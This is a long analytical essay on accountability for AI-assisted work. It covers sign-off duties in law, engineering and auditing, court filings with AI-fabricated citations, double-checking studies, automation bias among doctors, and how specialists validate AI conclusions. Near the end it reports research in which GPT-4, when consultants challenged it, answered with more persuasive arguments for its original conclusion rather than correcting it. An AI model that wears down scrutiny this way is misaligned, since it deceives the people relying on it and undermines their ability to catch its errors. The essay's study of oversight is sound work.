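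AI lets more people plausibly plead ignorance. The analyst didn't know hydrology, the manager didn't know the figure came from a chatbot, and the committee knew neither. Under Thompson's approach, someone must then decide what each of them should have found out, which is difficult if the organisation never told them.

Diffusion of responsibility means that someone may do less because others could act instead. It concerns how people behave beforehand, unlike the problem of many hands, which concerns who is to blame afterwards. Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) reports the classic experiment. Each student sat alone in a room and took turns talking about college life over an intercom with other speakers, who were all recordings. One speaker, who had mentioned being prone to seizures, seemed to have one and asked for help. Darley and Latané measured whether the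 student left the room to report it, and how quickly.

| Other people the participant thought could hear | Participants | Reported the seizure before the victim's voice cut off | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The participants who didn't respond were not indifferent. Many of them were visibly upset, and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right.

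If five bystanders each had a 31% chance of acting in time, and acted independently, the chance that at least one would act is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. With one bystander it was 85%. In this calculation, four extra people barely change the victim's chance of prompt help, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that more bystanders leave a victim worse off.

The participants in the experiment knew that others had heard the seizure but couldn't see what the others were doing about it. The hydrologist copied on the insurance memo was in much the same position, as are most people who receive a shared draft.

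The experiment otherwise differs greatly from an office review. The students were strangers who had a few minutes to respond to an unfamiliar situation. Colleagues usually have hours or days, know one another and can ask whether anyone has checked, and their employer can assign the check to one of them. However, the students knew that something was wrong. A reviewer reading a fluent memo has no such signal, so an error in it may prompt even less action than a cry for help. The experiment therefore makes diffusion of responsibility in office reviews plausible, but its percentages don't measure how often reviewers miss errors. Studies of double-checking at work are better evidence on that.

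Email provides a closer comparison. In *Private E-mail Requests and the Diffusion of Responsibility* (2002), Barron and Yechiam sent a request for information either to one person at a time or to five people at once. People who received it alone were more likely to reply, and their replies were longer and more helpful. Answering a stranger's question takes much less work than validating a flood estimate, but the recipients faced a choice much like the hydrologist's.

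Incentives can also diffuse responsibility. Aghion and Tirole point out that a superior has less reason to intervene when several superiors share the benefit. Suppose that checking the flood estimate would take £300 of a department head's time and save the company £1,000 on average, shared equally among five departments. The check is worthwhile for the company, but each head would spend £300 to gain £200. All five could understand this and still leave the estimate unchecked. Aghion and Tirole add that intervention is even harder if the superiors must all agree to it.

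### Reasons to hide AI use

The producer could make everyone else's job easier by saying which parts came from AI, but doing so may not be in the producer's interest.

Aghion and Tirole analyse a similar choice, in which a subordinate decides whether to share information that would make it easier for the superior to investigate. If the superior learns the answer and decides, the subordinate can expect a fraction β of the benefit that the subordinate's favourite project would bring. If the superior learns nothing, the subordinate gets that project with probability *e*. So the subordinate gains from sharing the information only if β is greater than *e*.

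Applied to the earlier example, which is not Aghion and Tirole's own, the model gives an analyst more reason to keep quiet about using AI the more often the analyst has an answer. If β is 0.6, an analyst who has an answer half the time does better with a well-informed manager, but one who has an answer 95% of the time does better if the manager signs without looking closely. A note reading "this figure came from a chatbot" makes a closer look more likely.

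The model leaves out an opposing motive. An analyst who fears blame for a wrong figure might want the manager to know where it came from, because then the manager has knowingly accepted the risk. Which motive is stronger probably depends on how the manager reacts.

Many workers expect others to think less of them for using AI. *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. Compared with people who imagined using an ordinary software tool at work, those who imagined using an AI tool expected others to find them lazier and less competent, and they were less willing to tell their manager about it. Other participants did judge employees more harshly for using AI. The penalty was smaller when AI was clearly useful for the task, which suggests that employees would tell a manager about their AI use more often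 if the manager treated AI as a normal tool.

Employees also seem to conceal their use of AI often. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of the employees who used AI at work, 57% said they had presented AI-generated content as their own. Some may not have been hiding anything important, since someone who uses a chatbot to polish an email may see no need to disclose it.

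In interviews by Bastos and Ribeiro, one intern said that claiming AI-assisted work as his own would mean taking credit that belonged to the tool. Another did not use AI at work because people can recognise its writing style. A junior developer in the same interviews worked under a senior who disliked AI and had taught him to work by hand. A rule against AI can have the same effect as a manager's disapproval, because someone who has broken it can't say where a figure came from without admitting the breach. The use of Copilot at West Midlands Police appears to have been unauthorised, and the chief constable learned of it late.

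Concealing a chatbot's role may make it clear whom to discipline over a figure, since someone who presents it as their own work can hardly blame the chatbot later. But concealment doesn't ensure that anyone can defend the figure. Bara argues that AI output already gets less scrutiny than it needs because it looks polished, and a reviewer who doesn't know that AI produced it has even less reason to look for the errors typical of AI.

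## What a supervisor's sign-off certifies and what it catches

The insurer's manager signed the flood memo to confirm that it was complete and ready for the pricing committee. The committee took the signature to mean that the figure was right. Few companies write down which of the two a signature means. Law, engineering and auditing define what it means because clients, courts and investors rely on signed documents from people they don't supervise. These definitions predate chatbots, and professional bodies have mostly applied them to AI without changes.

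### Lawyers certify a reasonable inquiry

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign each paper that lawyers file in US federal civil cases. Whoever presents the paper to the court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, the legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. Signing means the lawyer has certified that they made this inquiry, but it does not guarantee that the paper is correct.

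A signer's honest belief is not enough without a reasonable inquiry. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), a publisher that planted false entries in its directories to catch copiers accused a competitor of copying ten of them. The trial judge's law clerk spent an hour phoning the businesses listed and found that nine of the ten entries contained no false information. Justice O'Connor, writing for the Supreme Court, held that clients who sign court papers must meet the same objective standard of reasonable inquiry as lawyers.

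The signer also cannot hand the duty to someone else. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1989) held that a signing lawyer cannot rely on a trusted subordinate to make sure that a paper is sound. By signing, the lawyer also represents that he "personally has applied his own judgment". The Court concluded that judges could penalise only the individual who signed. A 1993 revision of Rule 11 changed that, and a firm now normally shares responsibility for what its lawyers file.

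Separate rules cover supervision, and most US states base theirs on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Under Rule 5.1, partners must make reasonable efforts to set up procedures that help the firm's lawyers follow the rules, and anyone who directly supervises a lawyer must make reasonable efforts to see that the lawyer complies. A supervisor is responsible for a junior's violation if they ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. Rule 5.3 imposes similar duties for help from nonlawyers.

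A junior lawyer is also bound by the professional rules, even when acting on someone else's instructions, according to the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 5.2 Responsibilities of a Subordinate Lawyer*. The exception is a subordinate who follows a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty, and whether a cited case exists is hardly arguable. Several lawyers can therefore be in breach over the same brief, though a court may not punish them equally. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware ruling against three lawyers that fined only two.

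The American Bar Association applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Under the opinion, managers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make sure that people are trained and follow those policies. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts may not have to read every contract if they have tested the tool on a smaller sample and found it accurate. Checking a sample is sensible for summaries, where errors of the same kind recur, but it works less well for a brief, where one fictitious case is enough to mislead a judge.

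The supervisor's duty is to make reasonable efforts, so a partner could meet it and still oversee a brief full of invented cases. A California law signed on 30 September 2026 covers the citations themselves, barring court papers from containing any citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified", according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). Lawyers must also tell the court when they have used generative AI. The law will probably take effect in January 2027.

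Legislators loosened the bill's wording across the drafts on CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). An earlier version required "the attorney" responsible for the filing to have "personally read and verified" each citation. The final version accepts verification by "an attorney" responsible and drops the reading requirement. A partner can apparently sign based on an associate's checks, as long as the associate shares responsibility for the filing. Large firms already work this way, but the partner needs some way of knowing that the associate did the checks.

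### Engineers must direct the work

Licensed engineers in the US may put their seal only on work over which they had "responsible charge". The National Society of Professional Engineers defines this as being actively engaged in the work from conception to completion, and making the engineering decisions or supervising those who do. Reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them does not qualify.

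NSPE's ethics board applied the definition to AI in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and draw up plans for changing the site's infrastructure. The mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts had just retired. The engineer had AI draft both documents, checked the report's key facts against journal articles, gave the plans only a cursory look, and sealed them. The client found that some dimensions did not line up and that safety features required by local regulations were missing.

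The board concluded that the engineer had acted unethically by sealing the plans without maintaining responsible charge. It accepted that the engineer had kept direction and control of the report, but objected to the engineer uploading the client's confidential information and leaving out technical citations.

These two verdicts fit the definition slightly awkwardly, because in both cases the engineer reviewed a draft that the AI had already produced. The board compares AI to an intern and says the engineer should set constraints before the work starts, then question the result until it meets professional standards. But the engineer had supplied the inputs for both documents, so the difference between the acceptable one and the unacceptable one seems to have been how thoroughly the engineer checked it.

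North Carolina's licensing board for engineers and surveyors set a stricter test in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). Engineers who use AI must be able to reproduce the AI's output without it, and should use it only on the kinds of projects they are already competent to do. They must also keep records of the input data, the output and how the output was validated.

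This test would have stopped the flood memo. Neither the analyst nor the manager could have reproduced the estimate, so neither could have sealed it, and the company would have had to bring in the hydrologist. But it also rules out the cross-field work that makes AI attractive to junior staff. Nor does passing the test show that someone who could check the work actually did. The NSPE's engineer was competent to find the missing safety features but didn't find them.

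### Audit partners must stay involved

An audit opinion gives reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence, that a company's accounts are free of material misstatement. A large audit takes far more work than one person can do or repeat, so auditing standards focus on how the engagement partner, the person in charge, supervises everyone else.

International Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised) requires the partner to be involved enough throughout the audit to judge whether the team's significant judgements and conclusions are appropriate. It also lists automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself, as a threat to auditors' judgement. In the US, Public Company Accounting Oversight Board standards likewise make the partner responsible for the engagement and its supervision, even when other team members help supervise.

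US standards also require a second reviewer, from outside the audit team, to evaluate the main judgements and approve the release of the firm's opinion on a listed company. This reviewer generally cannot have led either of the company's previous two audits, so they aren't defending their own earlier work.

Regulators have so far treated AI as one more thing to supervise. Britain's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025, together with a review of how the six largest firms approve automated tools. The review found that the firms did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. A partner may be able to ask whether a junior used an approved tool but have little way of knowing whether the tool is any good.

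| Profession | What the signature certifies | How far the signer can rely on others |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A belief formed after reasonable inquiry | Others may do the research, but the signer must apply personal judgement |
| Engineering | Competence in the subject and direction of the work | Others may work under the engineer's direction; a look at the finished design is not enough |
| Auditing | Reasonable assurance from an audit that followed the standards | The team does most of the work, the partner stays involved and a separate reviewer approves |

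An ordinary manager's signature usually certifies none of this. In all three professions, the signer has a duty to carry out before signing, and the signature only records that it was done. An organisation that requires the signature but not the duty gets little more than a name on the document.

### Sullivan & Cromwell had the safeguards

A firm can also file invented cases despite having the duty, the procedures and the signature. On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm that advises OpenAI, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later Andrew Dietderich, co-head of the firm's restructuring practice, wrote to the judge to apologise for fabricated citations and misquoted authorities in the motion.

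The firm had several precautions in place. In a letter quoted in Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*, Dietderich explains that lawyers must complete two training modules before they get access to generative AI, and that the firm tracks completion. In the training, lawyers learn to "trust nothing and verify everything". *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the firm's office manual requires lawyers to check AI-generated citations independently before anything goes to a court. The firm also had a general procedure for reviewing all citations, whether or not AI had supplied them.

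Nobody followed the AI policy for this motion, and the citation review then missed the AI's errors. The longest extract from the firm's letter appears in Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026). In it, the firm admits that the review also missed errors that appear to have been at least partly manual, which has attracted less attention than the hallucinations. The attached schedule lists roughly 40 corrections across the motion and related documents, including wrong volume and page numbers. Because reviewers missed both kinds of error, the simpler explanation is that the review was not working that week, rather than that AI errors are unusually hard to see. The motion was an emergency, so lack of time may have contributed.

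Training records are also weak evidence of checking. They can show that a lawyer finished a module on AI hallucinations, but not that anyone opened the cases cited in a particular motion.

Boies Schiller Flexner, a firm on the other side, found the errors. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up each case and needn't worry about offending a colleague. Law360 reports that earlier in 2026 Boies Schiller itself apologised to a court in Washington state, after its lawyers failed to catch hallucinated material from another firm working on the same side. Two incidents, probably involving different lawyers, prove little, but they fit the idea that people read an opponent's work more sceptically than a partner's. If so, the insurer's flood memo missed that more sceptical reading, because it had no opponent to read it.

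Dietderich took personal responsibility for missing the errors. That settled who was accountable to the court, but by then the motion had been on file for more than a week.

### Two judges' drafts that skipped review

In 2025 two US federal judges issued rulings that, unlike Sullivan & Cromwell's motion, had not gone through a review. In Newark, an intern for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT for legal research on a securities case, and the resulting opinion appeared on the public docket on 30 June. In Mississippi, a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a temporary restraining order issued on 20 July. Between them the rulings contained misquotations and references to people unconnected to the case, according to FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say*. The defendants' lawyers pointed out the errors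 in both cases, and the judges withdrew the rulings.

The judges explained themselves in letters that October, after questions from Senator Chuck Grassley. Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) both wrote that drafts in their chambers normally go through several levels of review, including a cite-checking tool, and that the one at issue in each case was an early draft that someone had docketed by mistake. Neals added that the intern had broken the chambers' and the law school's bans on generative AI and had told no one.

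They chose different reforms. Neals replaced an oral ban with a written one for all clerks and interns. He also strengthened the existing multi-level review but gave no details. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. His staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft.

Neither judge explained how a draft got onto the docket or whether he had read it first. If a draft was posted before review, a more careful review won't prevent the same failure. Wingate's requirement to attach printed copies of the cases might, because whoever is about to post the order can see if they are missing, and nobody can print an invented case. Neals's written policy makes the rule clear, but the intern had apparently already ignored two bans, so the policy may do more for people who want to comply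 than for anyone prepared to hide their AI use.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* quotes the federal courts' administrative office as saying that it does not systematically track such incidents. The office's interim guidance holds both the users of AI and those who approve its use accountable for the work. The blog advises litigants to check any ruling against them for hallucinations, which again leaves the checking to the losing side.

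### When two checkers are worse than one

After a check failed, Wingate added a second checker. Above the Law recommends a similar process for law firms, in which a junior lawyer prints the cases and checks every citation, and a more experienced lawyer then repeats the work. This should help, unless each lawyer is less careful because the other is also checking.

Suppose that 10% of drafts contain an error. The catch rates below are invented.

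| Arrangement | Errors each person catches | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 80% | 10% × 0.2 = 2% |
| Two checkers, both as careful as the one | 80% | 10% × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4% |
| Two checkers who rely on each other | 50% | 10% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% |

If two checkers are relaxed, the company pays for twice as many reviews as it would with one checker and lets more errors through. Two checkers can still be worth having if each is less effective than the single checker, since together they catch as many errors as that checker when each catches about 55%.

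The calculation assumes the checks are independent, so the second person is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error. Real checkers often miss the same things. If half the errors are typing mistakes that both always notice and half are hydrological mistakes that neither ever notices, each still catches 50%, but the second check catches nothing new and 5% of drafts go out wrong. A specialist's check of the content of the insurer's flood memo would have helped more than review by three more managers, who would also have missed the rainwater error.

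### What happened when researchers watched

Hospitals provide the best evidence on second checks because many require two nurses to check certain drugs. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital, then compared their observations with the patients' records to find errors.

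Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second, such as the answer to a dose calculation. The remaining doses had an incomplete check or none.

Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors when policy required the check. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. When nurses chose to double-check, the odds were 29% lower, which was significant. Perhaps required checks helped less because nurses wanted a signature rather than a second opinion, or the nurses who chose to check may have been more careful. The study can't separate these explanations, and its 36 independent checks are too few to show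 whether independence would have helped.

The checks were not cheap. At an average of 6.4 minutes each, a thousand took about 107 hours.

A randomised trial gives a better reason to keep second checks. Douglass and colleagues had 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses treat a simulated patient, and planted two errors (*A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, 2018). Every pair noticed that a vial contained the wrong drug when double-checking, compared with 54% with a single check. Detection of a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight rose from 9% to 33%, but the trial was too small to be confident about that increase.

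The second nurse helped most with the error that was visible on the label. Two-thirds of the double-checks still missed the wrong dose, which the nurses could find only by calculating it. Similarly, an approver can catch a wrong client name more easily than a wrong assumption.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, examined what happens when the first checker is a machine instead of a person. They asked 42 participants to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half were told that a robot had already inspected the boards. The robot marked most defects correctly but missed five. On average, participants who worked alone found 4.2 of those five, and those who followed the robot found 3.3.

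The people who followed the robot covered almost all of each board, took their time and rated their own effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suspect that they looked less attentively, which is hard to measure. A supervisor who scrolls through every page of an AI-assisted report and sincerely believes they have reviewed it may have the same problem, and nobody could detect it from a log of how long they had the document open.

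The robot was still useful. People missed 16% of these defects when working alone and 34% when checking after the robot. If a robot catches 90% of all defects and a person then misses 34% of the rest, 3.4% get through, compared with the 16% a person might miss alone. On these assumptions, the robot and person together do worse than a person alone only if the robot catches less than about 53%. So an employer has no reason to drop human checks after automated ones, but shouldn't assume the person will catch as much as they would alone. The experiment was small, and the participants had no career or client at stake.

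### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna signed off on automated recommendations with almost no review, according to an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes a system called PxDx that compares a patient's treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. When the two did not match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor, who could reject a whole batch at once without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

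That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending one minute on each claim would have taken 5,000 hours. A doctor's signature on a denial suggests that someone with medical training considered whether the patient needed the treatment, but 1.2 seconds per claim is too short to do that.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that it was used only after patients had received treatment, so it could not deny anyone care. These points are partly fair. A company may not need a doctor's close attention to notice that a test doesn't match any diagnosis on a list, and a short review does not show that the denial was wrong. But if the list really determines the outcome, the company could say so and name whoever is responsible for it. Patients could then challenge the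 list, whereas a doctor's signature leads them to think they are disputing a medical opinion about their own case.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They argue that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary, and that approving batches of automated denials did not meet that promise. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

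## How specialists validate an AI conclusion

A specialist's name adds support to a conclusion only if the specialist has worked on its content, which Cigna's doctors had no time to do. The hydrologist could have done this for the flood estimate, but nobody asked.

### What the hydrologist would have done

Suppose the manager does ask. A full validation of the flood estimate has six steps.

1. Restate the question. The hydrologist reads the insurance policies and finds that they cover rainwater as well as rivers. The question becomes how much the company will pay in an average year for damage to these 200 houses from any flood that the policies cover.
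2. Reach an answer before reading the AI's. Using drainage maps and rainfall records, the hydrologist puts the chance that a house floods in any year at roughly one in fifty. A rough figure is enough, because it only has to show whether the AI's figure is badly off.
3. Trace each material claim to a source. A claim is material if the decision would change were it false. The memo has three such claims: the number of houses, the chance of a flood and the cost of the damage. The one-in-a-hundred chance comes from a genuine map, which covers only rivers.
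4. Test the cases where an error would matter most. If the repair cost is 10% too low, the total is off by about £12,000. Leaving out rainwater puts it off by £120,000, so the flood chance deserves more of the hydrologist's time. Extreme cases matter too. An average of £120,000 a year could mean that two houses flood every year, or that all 200 flood together once a century and cost the company £12 million at once.
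5. State the limits. The corrected estimate may be good enough for setting premiums but not for deciding how much reinsurance to buy, and it will need redoing if the city rebuilds its drains.
6. Certify only what lies within one's competence. The hydrologist can vouch for the chance of a flood but not for the £60,000 repair cost, which is a question for someone who handles claims. Unless the hydrologist's note says so, the manager will probably assume that it covers both.

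Most people asked to "have a look" at a draft read it from top to bottom and stop if anything seems wrong. The flood memo would easily pass this kind of reading. Its arithmetic is correct, £600 a house is unremarkable, and one in a hundred is such a common figure in flood work that a hydrologist in a hurry might find it reassuring. Reading for plausibility is quick and catches gross mistakes, but language models are good at producing plausible text, so it often misses the errors in their output.

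The six steps might take a morning to check a memo that the analyst produced in a few minutes. Organisations adopt AI to reduce the load on their most skilled people, but checking its output properly takes those same people's skills, which Bara calls the validation paradox. A validator with only ten minutes should probably spend them on the first step, which is the quickest and would have exposed the problem with the flood estimate.

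### Effective challenge

American bank supervisors faced a version of this problem before chatbots. Banks relied on statistical models to value investments and approve loans, and few of the managers who used the results could check the mathematics. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge".

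The guidance defines effective challenge as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and "produce appropriate changes". It depends on three conditions:

- Incentives. Challengers have more reason to look hard if they did not build the model, have no stake in its passing, and work somewhere that pays and promotes people for good criticism.
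- Competence. They need the technical knowledge to analyse the model, and they should also know the business that uses it.
- Influence. They need explicit authority to challenge developers and users, and enough standing, or a boss with enough standing, to get problems fixed.

The insurer's hydrologist was competent but had little incentive to spend a morning on another department's memo, and nobody had decided whether the hydrologist could stop it. The intelligence commander at West Midlands Police was also competent but took no part in the report.

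Influence is the easiest condition to claim without having it. The guidance suggests looking for instances in which validation changed a model or its use. An organisation could do the same with AI-derived conclusions by counting how many of the last fifty its specialists altered or stopped. If the count is zero, the conclusions may all have been sound, but the organisation should check whether anyone listens to the specialists.

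The Federal Reserve and OCC also explain that the people who use a result can't be its only critics, because they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, an insurer's pricing committee might demand an explanation for a flood estimate that made its policies too expensive to sell, but accept a low estimate without question.

The guidance allows a model's developers and users to do some of the validation, because they may be the best people for it, provided that an independent person critically reviews their work and does further checks. It also allows for cases in which a model can't be validated before use, for example because data is lacking. The bank should then record that fact, tell the people who rely on the model and limit the risk in other ways. The insurer's manager could have met the second of these requirements by adding one sentence to the memo saying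 that no hydrologist had checked the figure.

### The replacement leaves out generative AI

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and assigns it to people with appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". Independence replaces incentives in SR 11-7's list, although the new guidance still warns about conflicts of interest between model builders and validators.

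A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to decide on suitable controls under their own risk management. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic like that in spreadsheets. It would not cover the flood estimate even if a bank's analyst had produced it, because a chatbot supplied the assumptions and the rest is multiplication. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it.

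The agencies meant the gap to be temporary. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies would soon ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative AI. On 4 November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework that does cover generative and agentic systems, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for all AI.

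The OCC's framework (2026) ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure and to how much a system can do without a person, more than to its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. Higher-stakes uses may call for more independent validation. This is sensible, but it should be applied carefully to drafts, because the flood estimate was also only a draft until the committee acted on it. The framework creates no binding requirements. According to a footnote, the OCC prepared the document with AI's help, and the content was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human", who is not named.

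### Experts follow wrong suggestions too

Effective challenge is based on the idea that a competent person who looks carefully will notice errors. Experiments in medicine have tested this by giving doctors wrong suggestions.

The best-known study predates the wide use of chatbots in hospitals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays for signs of cancer and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 X-rays, the researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

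| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was correct. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got most of the X-rays wrong. A hospital would be unlikely to keep a system that was wrong 30% of the time, so these figures show how readers react to an error, not how often errors would harm patients.

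*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a later randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. Half of the doctors had advice without errors, while the other half had advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with planted errors, the bad advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each of those cases. All of the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to assess its output critically. Because they all took it, the trial can't show whether the course helped, but it clearly didn't fully protect them from bad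 advice.

Asking an AI system to explain its conclusion is not a reliable way to check it. *AI Consilium* (2026), which introduces a test of AI second opinions in medicine, describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

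### When the source seems to agree

Cited sources should help a doctor check an AI's answer better than an explanation does, because the doctor can read the sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first recording an answer to each one alone. They then saw the answer and citations given by an AI system called CORA, judged whether each citation supported that answer, and gave a final answer.

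With CORA, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

The problem arose in the 48 decisions where the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no citation supporting CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random. Doctors who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support in a source, or the questions with convincing citations may have been harder.

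Even so, the result fits the flood estimate well. An analyst who clicked on the AI's link would have found a reputable map that did give a chance of one in a hundred, but for river flooding. The third step in the validation therefore has to include checking whether a source answers the restated question, which an analyst can't do without restating it first.

Doctors still have reason to consider citations, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the doctors who rated them saw a supporting citation, and on 65.8% when they did not. The published counts also imply that CORA alone was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, slightly more often than the doctors, who could overrule it after seeing its answers.

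That result is evidence against assuming that a specialist's review must improve the work. It may not generalise, because the questions came from public collections that the model may have seen in training, and because a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient. But an organisation that adds a validator should still find out whether the validator removes more errors than they introduce. Planting known errors in the work is one way to measure how many the validator removes.

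### Answering before looking

Chanda's doctors wrote down their own answers first, but in 15 of those 23 cases they still gave up a correct answer. So the second step of the validation does not protect a specialist from a persuasive wrong answer.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others only after recording a provisional answer. Those who answered first were no slower, but they were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion, which suggests that people can become attached to their own first answer as well as to the AI's.

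It is less clear whether the order improves accuracy. *AI Consilium* reports that in a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. Neither arrangement was automatically better than the AI alone.

A doctor making a diagnosis needs only the best final answer, but a validator also needs to know how much an agreement with the AI is worth. That depends on whether the validator answers before seeing the AI's answer. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong and a specialist working alone gets 20% wrong, independently of the AI. They will agree on 74% of questions (72% where both are right and 2% where both are wrong). When they agree, the chance that the answer is wrong is 2 in 74, or about 2.7%. If the specialist reads the AI's answer first and adopts it,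 they agree every time and the answer is wrong in 10% of cases. In both situations, the manager sees the same agreement between the AI and the specialist.

In the same example, the AI and the specialist disagree on 26% of questions, and the AI is right in about 69% of those disagreements (18 of the 26 percentage points). A disagreement should therefore be investigated, not automatically settled in the specialist's favour. The Federal Reserve and OCC gave similar advice about benchmarking, which means comparing a model's results with estimates from another source. A discrepancy calls for investigation but doesn't prove that the model is wrong, and a close match may give "a false degree of comfort". If the hydrologist had used the same river map as the AI, both would have arrived at £120,000.

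### Arguing with the model

Many people validate an answer by going back to the chatbot and questioning it. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo and colleagues (2025) studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group who did this with GPT-4 while working on a business problem. The consultants checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies and pushed back on conclusions they doubted. GPT-4 often responded with a more persuasive case for its answer instead of simply correcting it. Its replies included apologies, additional data and analysis, or longer, more confident explanations of its reasoning. Randazzo and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing".

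The consultants challenged the AI, as training courses teach people to do, and each time it produced more text in favour of its original conclusion. An approver who later hears that a consultant "challenged the AI on this several times" may be reassured, even though the challenges produced no evidence from outside the conversation.

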